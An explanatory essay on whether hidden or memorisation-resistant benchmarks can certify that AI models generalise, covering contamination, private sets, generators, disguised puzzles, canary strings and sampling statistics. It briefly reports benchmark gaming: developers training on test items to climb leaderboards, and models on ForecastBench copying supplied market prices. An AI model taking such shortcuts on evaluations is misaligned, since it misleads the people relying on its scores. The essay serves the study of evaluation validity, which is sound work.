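# Whether memorisation-resistant benchmarks can certify generalisation of AI models

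## What these benchmarks test and what a certificate would claim

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Anyone can download the questions, and usually the answers, for most well-known benchmarks. The makers of a memorisation-resistant benchmark try to ensure that a model has not seen any of the tasks before the test. Some keep their tasks secret. Others write new tasks after a model has finished training, or generate a new batch for every run. They all want to measure generalisation, meaning success on tasks that differ from those in training. A prominent example is the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles and games.

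A high score on such a test looks like better evidence of generalisation than a high score on a public one, so an auditor might rely on it, a regulator might require it, or a testing body might use it to certify that a model generalises. How well the score supports these uses depends on exactly what the certificate claims, which tasks and system it covers, and how long it applies.

### Two scores of 90%

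Suppose two language models each score 90% on a public mathematics test. Model A's training data came from the web and happened to include the test with its worked solutions, while Model B's did not. If an examiner changes the numbers in every question, Model B should still score near 90%. Model A's score may fall a long way, or it may hold up, since a model can have seen the answers and still be good at mathematics. Model A's original 90% is therefore no evidence of whether it is good at mathematics.

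Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Memorisation is answering from stored training examples, or close variants of them, instead of working the task out. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, uses "contamination" only for inadvertent inclusion. The definition here also covers deliberate inclusion, because intent makes no difference to what the score is worth. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists routes to contamination including benchmark files in web scrapes, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and developers adding test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

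In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) built Model A in the laboratory. They trained small language models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell back to practically zero, the level of uncontaminated models. The result is easy to interpret partly because models this small could not do competition mathematics. A large commercial model would combine memorisation with competence, so its scores would drop only partly and the drop would be harder to interpret.

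Questions are harder to read when they refer to their subjects only indirectly. Reddy and Karmakar gave six large models 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the questions were reworded this way. Two models lost 14.6 points each, and GPT-4o lost none. But GPT-4o had also written the reworded questions, which may have favoured it, and it scored nine points higher on the plain paraphrases than on the originals. With about 17 questions per subject, much of the variation in these results could be noise.

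A separate problem is that Model B's 90% doesn't specify what it is a percentage of. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines the relevant terms precisely. An item is a single question or prompt. A task is a source of items together with a rule that turns the model's output into a score. Often the source holds only one item, such as "17 + 26", so the task and the item are effectively the same. A task family is the set of all tasks that a claim covers, usually tasks that share a structure or a way of being generated. Addition of whole numbers is a family of infinitely many tasks, and any test can include only a finite number of them.

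Test designers also sort their tasks by who can see them. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides them into three sets. Anyone can inspect the public set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but the tester sends it to commercial models through their APIs, so the tasks pass through another company's servers and some may leak. The tester runs the fully private set only on systems it controls. Companies seldom hand over their strongest models, so the scores that attract the most attention tend to come from the less secure semi-private set.

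### New to the system, new to its developer

The AI researcher François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, set out the framework behind them in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He looks instead at how far a system can go beyond the data and knowledge it was given, and he sorts this ability into degrees.

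Local generalisation is the ability to handle new examples of a known task from a known source. An image classifier shows it by telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on thousands of labelled ones. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the makers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks, across domains that nobody fixed in advance, when those tasks share only abstract features with anything the system has met. Living beings are the only known examples of systems with this ability. A claim that a model generalises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tasks it covers and how different they are from the training data.

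Chollet draws another distinction, independent of these grades. He calls generalisation system-centric if the task is new only to the system, and developer-aware if it is also new to the developer. The developer matters because people who know what a test looks like can put their own intelligence into the system through code, prompts or training examples. The test then measures their foresight as well as the model's ability.

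Targeted training is practice on tasks made to resemble a benchmark, without access to its hidden items. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hidden puzzles and a published sample in the same format. A developer could have a model generate a million puzzles like the sample, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation describes such a loop and believes that something similar happened to the first two versions of its own test, whether by accident or design. All 100 hidden puzzles would still be new to the system, but each would have close neighbours in the training data, so a result that looks like broad generalisation may be local.

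Keeping test items secret ensures only that they are new to the system. For the test to be new to developers as well, it must use a held-out task family, a kind of task that no developer has seen. That novelty does not last, because developers can practise for a test once they know its format.

Whether it matters that a developer trained a model on tasks like those in the test depends on what the score is used for. Chollet wants to measure intelligence, and such training spoils that measurement. An insurer that wants a model to read claim forms has no reason to mind that the developer generated a million of them for training, provided that the forms in the test resemble the ones the insurer receives.

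### Three claims behind one score

People can cite a score of 90% on a hidden test to support any of three claims: that the model did not memorise these items, that it succeeds on this family of tasks, or that it generalises broadly. Readers easily move from one claim to the next, although each needs more evidence than the one before.

For a public test, even the claim about memorisation is hard to establish from outside. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applies two contamination detectors to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta and finds the signals "suggestive rather than definitive". The companies have not fully disclosed their training data, so nobody outside can check whether a detector is right. Reddy and Karmakar tested the same 513 MMLU questions in two ways. A web search for the question and its answer flagged 13.8% of them, while a fill-in-the-blank probe flagged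 72.5% on average. Part of the gap probably arises because the probe counts a hit when the model restores a missing word in a question, which a good reader can often guess from context. The clearest advantage of a hidden test is that the model cannot have stored items that never left the tester's hands before the test, though this only rules out memorisation of those particular items.

A claim of success on a family of tasks also requires a description of the family and a test sample drawn from it in a known way. The wording of the claim matters because of what Wu and colleagues prove. Random draws are enough to estimate a model's *average* performance on a family, however the model works internally, but they can't in general show that it gets *every* task right, because its errors may be confined to a small part of the family that the test didn't sample. Sampling error aside, many benchmarks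 lack the description or the known sampling method. A hundred questions that an author happened to think of are not a random sample from a described family, even if they are kept perfectly secret.

A claim of broad generalisation needs evidence from other families of tasks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show that training can raise accuracy on unseen problems from one benchmark without raising it on a related benchmark. They split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as short stories, in half. They then trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on semantic duplicates of one half, which pose the same underlying problems in different words. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related benchmark.

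The paper calls this pattern shallow generalisation. The model had not memorised the items in the untouched half and had really become better at MuSR problems, but nothing suggests that it had become a better reasoner. The flat result on TrueDetective calls for some caution, because Olmo 3 scored 28% where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to register an improvement. Even so, revealing the limit required a different benchmark, because more MuSR items, however well hidden, would only have tested the model on MuSR problems.

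### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a statement by an accountable body that a named system meets a stated criterion. It specifies a scope, a confidence level and an expiry date. The table compares an invented certificate with what a leaderboard typically provides.

| Part | Invented certificate | Typical leaderboard entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model X, version 3.2, in a specified harness, one attempt per task, no web access | A model name, sometimes with an effort setting |
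| Criterion | At least 85% of answers correct | A score and a rank, with no pass mark |
| Scope | Spreadsheet-formula tasks in English from a specified generator | The name of the benchmark |
| Confidence | Within 3 points of the true rate, with 95% probability | Often nothing, sometimes an error bar |
| Issuer | A named laboratory that answers for the statement | Whoever runs the board |
| Expiry | 12 months, or any change to the system, or any leak of test items | None |

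The harness in the first row is the software that sets a model's prompt, memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. It belongs in the certificate because the same model can score very differently in two harnesses, and a buyer may use one in which the model was never tested.

The confidence entry has an exact meaning. Let C be the model's true performance over the whole family and Ĉ the estimate from the test. In the definition that Wu and colleagues use, an evaluation achieves error ε with failure probability δ if

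Pr(|Ĉ − C| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every model in the class under consideration. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, the procedure lands within three points of the truth at least 95 times in 100. A laboratory that wants to certify 85% on those terms should therefore ask for a measured score of 88%. The 95% describes the testing procedure. It is not the chance that the model gets the next formula right.

A leaderboard score can be accurate and useful without a statement of its limits. It ranks systems on one set of tasks on one day, and anyone who bases a decision on it takes on the risk. The issuer of a certificate takes on part of that risk, so it must state the limits of what it certifies.

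### How much weight a hidden test can bear

Those who regard hidden tests as the best evidence available argue mainly that the alternatives are weak. Spiesberger and colleagues found that no single standard method of cleaning training data removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they had located. Detectors give the uncertain signals described above, and a developer's own assurance is not proof. Hidden tests, by contrast, work even when nobody outside can inspect a model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation takes this view but sets two conditions: the hidden tasks must lie outside the distribution of anything public, and official scores should come from systems that nobody specially prepared for the test. These conditions are demanding, and even the best available evidence may not be good enough for a given certificate.

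A more cautious view is that hidden tests can refute a claim of generalisation but cannot confirm one. If a developer claims that a model has general reasoning ability and it fails new puzzles that untrained people solve, the failure is evidence against the claim, but a pass may come from practice, luck or a leak. A proof by Wu and colleagues supports this view for claims of perfect performance. It shows that, for broad classes of models, a tester who sees only outputs cannot reliably tell a flawless model from one with many errors without an enormous number of queries. But they also show that sampling can certify average performance on a well-defined family of tasks, so the view goes too far if it rules out every certificate.

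Failing a benchmark also does not refute generalisation as cleanly as the argument requires, because a failure, like a success, is a result for a particular system under particular conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that in one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand.

The harshest critics see no basis for certification at all. Their best argument is that the proofs just mentioned assume the tester knows the full task family in advance. No one has a list of all reasoning tasks, so a tester has nothing to sample from when assessing a claim about "reasoning". Critics also doubt the benchmarks' construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A model's score on grid puzzles may be accurate but useless as a guide to how well it drafts legal documents. These objections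 are serious for a certificate of broad generalisation, but they have little force against the invented spreadsheet certificate, because the generator defines the task family and the certificate claims nothing beyond it.

Driving examiners can license people without testing them on every road because long experience shows that someone who can park in one street can nearly always park in the next. Defenders of certificates for AI models can cite this precedent, but they would need data on how well a model's success in one family of tasks predicts its success in another. The MuSR experiment is a reason not to assume that it predicts this well.

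## Ways of giving a model tasks it has not seen

Training data can help a model on a test in three ways. It may contain an exact copy of a test item, a paraphrase of one, or many similar problems from which the model learns a template, a solution pattern that fits them all. Test designers have at least seven methods of preventing this help. All seven do something about exact copies, but none does much about templates unless the designer also invents a new kind of task.

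### Private sets

The simplest method is to write the tasks and never publish them. This keeps exact copies out of training data as long as nothing leaks, and paraphrases are also unlikely to appear there unless the author adapted the tasks from published material. Secrecy does not prevent the tasks from following templates that are common in training data, as school algebra problems do.

Private tests mostly create problems for people other than the tester. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that private tests make results hard for outsiders to verify, limit how often anyone can run the tests and put open-source developers at a disadvantage. Everyone also has to trust whoever holds the questions.

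### Tasks newer than the model

A tester can instead use only tasks that appeared after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so a tester can leave out any that a model might have seen. This method depends on the developer stating the cut-off date accurately. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that people usually estimate the cut-off from the data used in the first stage of training, and that later stages may add newer material. New problems are also useful only for a limited time, because later models can train on them.

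Karger and colleagues avoid both difficulties by asking about events that have not happened yet. Every night their system gathers questions from nine sources. Some are prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. The others are data series, which the system uses to fill in fixed templates for questions, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Every two weeks developers receive a set of questions and have 24 hours to return a probability for each. Each set originally had 1,000 questions, partly so that nobody could answer them all by hand in that time, but now has 500.

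The basic measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

A model cannot have memorised an answer that does not exist yet, but it can take other shortcuts. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update on the benchmark, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that several models copied the market prices that came with the questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Market prices are good forecasts, so copying them earned a good score. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, Dominus (2026) calculates that by August 2026, 442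 of 527 entries had done significantly worse than the market price and, after a correction for the number of tests, none had demonstrably beaten it.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate predictions. Both the systems and the superforecasters saw the market prices, so access to prices did not make the comparison unfair. But matching superforecasters on market questions may take little more than reading a price and adjusting it slightly. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to use statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

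The main drawback of using future events is the delay. The institute waits 50 days before it adds a system to the main leaderboard, and a question about 2030 has no final answer until 2030. An old set of questions is also not a fair test of a new model, which may have seen the answers in training. Developers can still train models on questions built from the same templates, and Karger and colleagues publish past forecasts and the reasoning behind them for use in training.

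### Templates and generators

A tester can turn a problem from a public test into a template and have a program fill in new values for every test. For example, suppose the problem asks how many rolls a baker has left after filling 4 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 30. The answer is 4 × 12 − 30 = 18, so the template is a × b − c. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school arithmetic, works roughly like this.

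The smallest change is to the numbers. If the baker has 7 trays of 15 rolls and sells 42, the answer is 63, so a model that has only stored "18" gets it wrong. But a model that has learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third still gets it right, even if it doesn't use the rest of the question. Changing the baker to a librarian and the rolls to books makes little difference to such a model.

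A larger change is to ask for a different quantity. For example, if each tray holds 15 rolls, and the baker sells 42 and has 63 left, how many trays did she fill? The answer is (63 + 42) / 15 = 7. The quantities are related in the same way as before, but multiplying and then subtracting no longer gives the answer.

The tester can also change the problem so that it needs a different method of solution. In one such version, some trays hold 12 rolls and others hold 15, every tray is full, and the baker has 81 rolls. How many trays of each kind does she have? The original formula doesn't work here, so the solver has to find whole numbers that satisfy 12x + 15y = 81. The only solution is three trays of each kind.

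A program can make endless changes of the first kind, if someone adds a check to reject impossible problems, such as one where the baker sells more rolls than she baked. Changing the method requires a person to think of a new problem, which may be harder than the old one. If a model fails the new problem, the tester can't tell whether it had memorised the original or isn't good enough at mathematics.

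Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, face the same ambiguity with computer code. Possible changes to a program include renaming variables, altering constants and reorganising the structure. The team made progressively stronger changes to the inputs of coding tasks, all small enough that a person would ignore them, and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive levels. They acknowledge that either memorisation or a gap in the model's knowledge can cause a large drop. Across eight open models and 19 benchmarks, they found unexpectedly small drops on CVEFixes and Defects4J, two collections of software faults that researchers often suspect have leaked into training data. A small drop suggests that the models can do the task without the exact wording, though it doesn't show that they never saw the data.

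### Disguising known material

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that changing the values in a template leaves a question close to ones the model may have seen, so it changes the writing system instead. It uses 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives some words or phrases in a language with their translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate new ones. A solver who already knows the language can skip the inference, so the team swapped letters throughout each puzzle to make up to six disguised versions. This produced a benchmark of 6,995 questions, including the originals.

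Swapping letters carelessly would ruin a puzzle. The Turkish suffix for "without" depends on the last vowel of the word it attaches to. It is -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u, so "ev" (house) becomes "evsiz" (homeless). If a tester exchanges e with o and i with u everywhere, these become "ov" and "ovsuz", and the solver can still find the rule. If the tester exchanges only e with o, the result is "ovsiz" and the pattern breaks. Experts therefore had to write a separate set of permitted swaps for every puzzle, which takes a lot of work at the start, but producing new versions afterwards takes very little.

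The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles, but no model scored above 0.48 on the disguised ones. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the disguised ones. It sometimes answered the original questions by translating directly into a language it knew, such as Welsh.

Most of the gap probably comes from knowledge of the languages. Scores dropped by a similar amount on five puzzles that the Olympiad had not yet published, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. Disguising the language also made the largest difference for widely spoken languages such as Japanese and Italian. Whether a tester should remove this advantage depends on the claim being tested, since a company that needs a Turkish translator wants a model that knows Turkish.

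Part of the gap may also come from the strangeness of the text. In a trial with 172 people on six easier puzzles, disguising the puzzles lowered their scores by 5.7 percentage points. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost 5.8 points on the same puzzles. So on that small set, the drop is no evidence that the models relied on prior knowledge more than people did. This may not hold for the harder puzzles, where people might also lose more.

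How far scores drop depends heavily on the disguise. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports average drops of 41% to 49% on disguised logic questions. In one version, planets stand for numbers, so that Venus means 2 and Mars means 4. A solver has to decode the planets before starting on the logic, and this extra work may explain some of the drop. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) finds only a mild decline when the terms in the rules of 35 games are replaced. Scores fell least with random strings and most with ordinary dictionary words, perhaps because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules. The size of a drop is therefore a poor measure of memorisation without a human comparison like the one in LingOly-TOO.

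Altered tests can also stop being new to models. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence that models have already trained on some common kinds of altered text, including altered versions of known tests.

### Problems written by models

Writing good questions takes experts a long time, so some researchers give the job to language models. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, built FLAME, a system that writes multiple-choice problems from textbooks. An expert chooses the books, and the team removes the exercises so that the system doesn't copy them. Gemini 3.1 Pro works out a chain of reasoning steps using ideas from a chapter, then writes a question that the chain answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps and the answer and sends faulty questions back for repair. Checking a worked solution is easier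 than solving the problem, which should make the answer key more reliable.

The system produced 1,854 problems on machine learning and finance for $515, or about 28 cents each. Two experts spent 118 hours checking samples of the problems, about 24 minutes on each. They found wrong answers in 3 of 100 randomly chosen machine-learning problems and in none of 102 finance problems. Islam and colleagues compare this favourably with a documented error rate of 6.5% in MMLU. The comparison looks sound for finance, but 3 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 8.5%, so the machine-learning set's error rate may be no lower than MMLU's.

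The team tested for memorisation by hiding one of the wrong answer options and asking three leading models to reproduce it. The models succeeded much less often on the generated problems than on three existing benchmarks, which suggests that the generated problems were new. However, the model that wrote them was trained on many other exercises and may have reworked some without anyone noticing.

The method may also favour two of the 12 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, because it keeps a question only if these two, as writer and checker, can agree on its answer. The same requirement makes the method less suitable for testing models stronger than the ones that wrote the questions. Islam and colleagues accept that the writer models' abilities limit the quality of the problems.

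### Publishing a test that models cannot learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues want to publish tests in a form that a model can answer but cannot learn from. Their idea relies on how a Transformer, the design behind most language models, processes text. The model splits a question into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token in every layer. It uses the stored keys and values (the KV cache) to write its answer and doesn't need the question's words again. But in training it learns by predicting each token from the ones before, so it needs the tokens themselves.

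A tester would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model. The tester would keep the question secret but publish the resulting cache, the internal state of the last token just before the final layer, and the correct answer in plain text. Each model has its own internal numbers, so anyone testing a different model would first have to translate the cache. Al-Lawati and colleagues expect that a fairly simple mathematical mapping, computed from the two models' weights, could do this.

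The paper proposes the scheme but does not test the whole process. The cache has to hold enough of the question for a model to answer it, so someone who can run the anchor model might recover the question by adding a request to repeat it. Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss other attacks that recover the text from a cache, which work well on an older Transformer design and less well on newer ones. They suggest keeping the anchor model's weights private as a defence, but their near-term translation method needs those weights.

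The scheme also has practical drawbacks. For Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, a cache for 100,000 tokens is 50 GB, or about 350 MB after heavy compression. The scheme is poorly suited to interactive tests, because each action changes what the model sees next. And since testers would publish some sample questions in plain text, developers could still generate similar ones for practice.

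### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that test makers put in a benchmark's files. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any file that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the start of the code and ask for the rest. A model that completes the code has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it.

Canary strings are easy to add, but they work only if the developer searches for them and deletes the documents that contain them, which outsiders can't check. A dishonest developer could use the string to find the test. Honest developers will also miss some copies, because people who discuss a question on a forum have no reason to include the string. Broader filters help only partly. According to Al-Lawati and colleagues, filters that look for matching text miss paraphrases and translations, while those that look for similar meaning can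 delete too much. Test material can also get back into training data indirectly, through text written by a contaminated model.

### New items and new families

A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a test based on such ciphers, because anyone can encode an unlimited number of new texts and no model could memorise them all. But only 25 shifts change the text in the English alphabet, and a single rule covers them all. A model that has practised enough to learn the rule can decode texts it has never seen. This is real generalisation within this family of tasks, but the model's score is very little evidence of how well it would solve any other kind of puzzle.

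The paper also requires that such a test keep measuring the same abilities at the same difficulty. This makes scores comparable from year to year, but it also lets developers practise for the test months ahead. Every generator involves this trade-off. Running one longer produces only more items from the same family.

To create a new family, someone has to think of a kind of task that developers haven't prepared for, which ARC-AGI-3 attempts with its hidden games. This is slow and expensive, and the tasks become less novel as developers practise. A narrow claim, such as one about spreadsheet formulas, needs only new items from one family.

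The table shows how well each method stops the three kinds of training material from helping a model.

| Method | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Learned templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set | Blocked until something leaks | Mostly blocked, unless the author adapted public material | Open, unless the tasks are of a new kind |
| Items newer than the training data | Blocked if the cut-off date is right | Mostly blocked, though new items may repeat old ideas | Open |
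| Questions about future events | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Template with new numbers | Stored answers no longer work | Stored answers no longer work | Open |
| Problem with a new method of solution | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked until developers practise the method |
| Disguised material | Mostly blocked, unless the model sees through the disguise | Mostly blocked, on the same condition | Open |
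| Problems written by models | Blocked until publication | Partly blocked, since the writer may rework known exercises | Open |
| Unlearnable release | Blocked if nobody can recover the text | Blocked on the same condition | Open |
| Canary string | Blocked only if developers filter their data | Open, since reworded copies usually lack the string | Open |

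## What passing unseen tasks proves statistically

If a model has never seen a test's tasks, a good score can't come from memorised answers to them. How far the score applies to other tasks is then a sampling problem, like how far an opinion poll applies to people who weren't polled.

### Sampling from one family

Suppose a generator can produce a billion spreadsheet-formula tasks, and a model would fail a fraction p of them. If the tester draws n tasks at random, the model passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The calculation is the same for a language model, a person or a table of stored answers, because it depends only on the share of failures and on the tasks being drawn at random.

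A model that fails 10% of the task family would have only a 0.3% chance of passing 55 tasks out of 55. At a failure rate of 5.3% the chance is 5%, so if a model passes all 55, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 5.3%. (Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a quick estimate of this limit.) The true rate may well be zero, but 55 tasks are too few to show it.

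When a model fails some tasks, testers usually put a margin of error around the score. If the model passes a share s of n tasks, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean score of 62.7% in September 2026 on the 55 games in the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3. A model can earn partial credit on a game, so the exact margin depends on how much the 55 scores vary. The margin is largest, at 12.8 points, if every game scores either 0% or 100%. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would be about 8 points. These margins assume that the games are a random sample from some larger set.

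This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show how it fails when there are few results. The failure is clearest with a perfect score. If a model passes 55 out of 55 tasks, s = 1 and the standard error is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model's accuracy were known exactly. The failure is less visible in simulated tests with 100 questions, where intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

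Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard formula for pass-or-fail results, or a Bayesian interval based on the initial assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. For 55 passes out of 55, the Wilson interval runs from 93.5% to 100%. Their simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the standard ones.

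### The same tasks again, or other tasks like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the test, and it is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, so it is also uncertain because the test could have included other questions. Certifying a model for a task family requires an estimate of generalized accuracy, which has the wider margin of error. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on a set of science questions but not in generalized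 accuracy.

Repeating a test reduces the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on each one. In his example, the model's chance of solving a question is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The first part is then 1/12 and the second 1/6, and averaging K attempts at every question gives the mean score a variance of

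(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n.

With 55 questions and one attempt at each, the margin of error is about 13.2 points. Four attempts at each question reduce it to about 9.3, but getting it below 7.6 requires more questions, no matter how many attempts are made. The tester has to average the attempts, since keeping the best one would inflate the score.

Comparing two models takes more data than many leaderboards have. Giving both models the same questions helps, because some questions are hard for both and this shared difficulty cancels out. Even so, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, under assumptions he regards as reasonable. Under the same assumptions, the smallest difference that a 55-question test would detect 80% of the time is about 12.6 points.

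### Related tasks count for less

All these calculations treat the results as independent. But many tests contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or many puzzles from one generator. A model that understands the passage will probably get most of the questions about it right, so the fifth question adds less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if a model always passes or fails a whole group together. When every group has m items, the variance of the mean score is larger than for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

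1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula follows from adding variances, since each item contributes its own variance plus ρ times that amount for each of the m − 1 items related to it. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tasks that would provide as much information.

If a test has 20 task families with 50 items each and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 items give about as much information as 64 independent ones. If the model scores 80%, the margin of error is 9.8 points, whereas a calculation that ignored the families would give 2.5. The table shows how these figures change with the layout of the test, again with ρ = 0.3.

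| Families | Items per family | Total items | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 15.7 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 150.7 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Writing ten times as many items for the same 20 families barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Spreading the original 1,000 items over 100 families instead would quadruple the effective sample size, but new families are much harder to produce than new items.

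A tester doesn't have to guess ρ, because the results themselves show how closely related items agree. Miller recommends calculating the clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same group. If the model tends to do well or badly on both members of a pair, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller applied the formula to results from models made by Anthropic, his employer. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The design effect is the square of this ratio, so the 9,622 questions in DROP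 gave only as precise an estimate as about 1,030 independent ones would. The MGSM ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, close to the value in the example above.

The clustered formula needs a reasonable amount of data too. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, with at most 100 questions per test, both it and the ordinary formula gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave wide enough ones. The correction is most needed for tests with just a few families, which also provide the least data for calculating it.

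The grouping of items into families matters more when a certificate covers families that were not in the test. If it covers only the 20 tested families, the tester can estimate performance on each from its 50 items, and the average over all 20 has a margin of 2.5 points or less. For a claim about other families, the sample size is 20, however many items each family contains. Even if a model is flawless on all 20 and the tester chose them at random from a larger population of families, up to 14% of that population could still be families the model does not fully master, at 95% confidence.

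A test that uses only one family, such as the Caesar ciphers described earlier, cannot show how much performance varies between families, however many items it contains.

### Several environments at once

A single average is often not enough, because a company that sells a model to 20 customers may want to know its accuracy for each of them, and each sends a different mixture of tasks. Wu and colleagues ask how many test questions this takes. They call each mixture an environment, meaning a probability distribution over tasks (in ARC-AGI-3 the same word means a single game). The tester knows all m environments and may use earlier results to choose each question, but sees only the model's score on it. The tester must estimate the model's average performance in every environment so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the m estimates is off by more than ε.

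In the worst case, the tester can do little better than test each environment separately. To prove this, Wu and colleagues imagine that every environment contains a single task that appears in no other. The model fails each task at a rate slightly above or below one half, depending on an independent coin flip, so results on one task give no information about the others. Distinguishing the two rates takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts, so covering all m environments takes on the order of m/ε². Finding only the model's worst environment is no easier, because any of them could be the worst.

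The theorem gives only the rate of growth, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard sampling bound, can be used to estimate the scale. With 20 customers, about 1,340 questions per customer, or 27,000 in all, are enough to give 95% confidence that all 20 accuracy estimates are within five percentage points of the true values.

Testing a model in several environments takes far fewer tasks when the environments overlap. Suppose one office's tasks are 80% sums and 20% date formulas, and another office's are 20% sums and 80% date formulas. The tester can draw one sample, half sums and half date formulas, and use it for both offices. Weighting each sum by 1.6 and each date formula by 0.4 restores the first office's proportions. The same sample can be reweighted for any office whose mixture falls between these two.

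Reweighting has a cost, because the results with large weights dominate the estimate and make it noisier. Wu and colleagues measure the cost with the χ² divergence between an environment p and the shared sample's distribution q:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(z)²/q(z) − 1

where the sum covers all possible tasks z. The tester looks for the q that makes the largest of these divergences as small as possible. That smallest value is the χ²-radius, V, and the number of questions needed is at most of the order of

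(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε².

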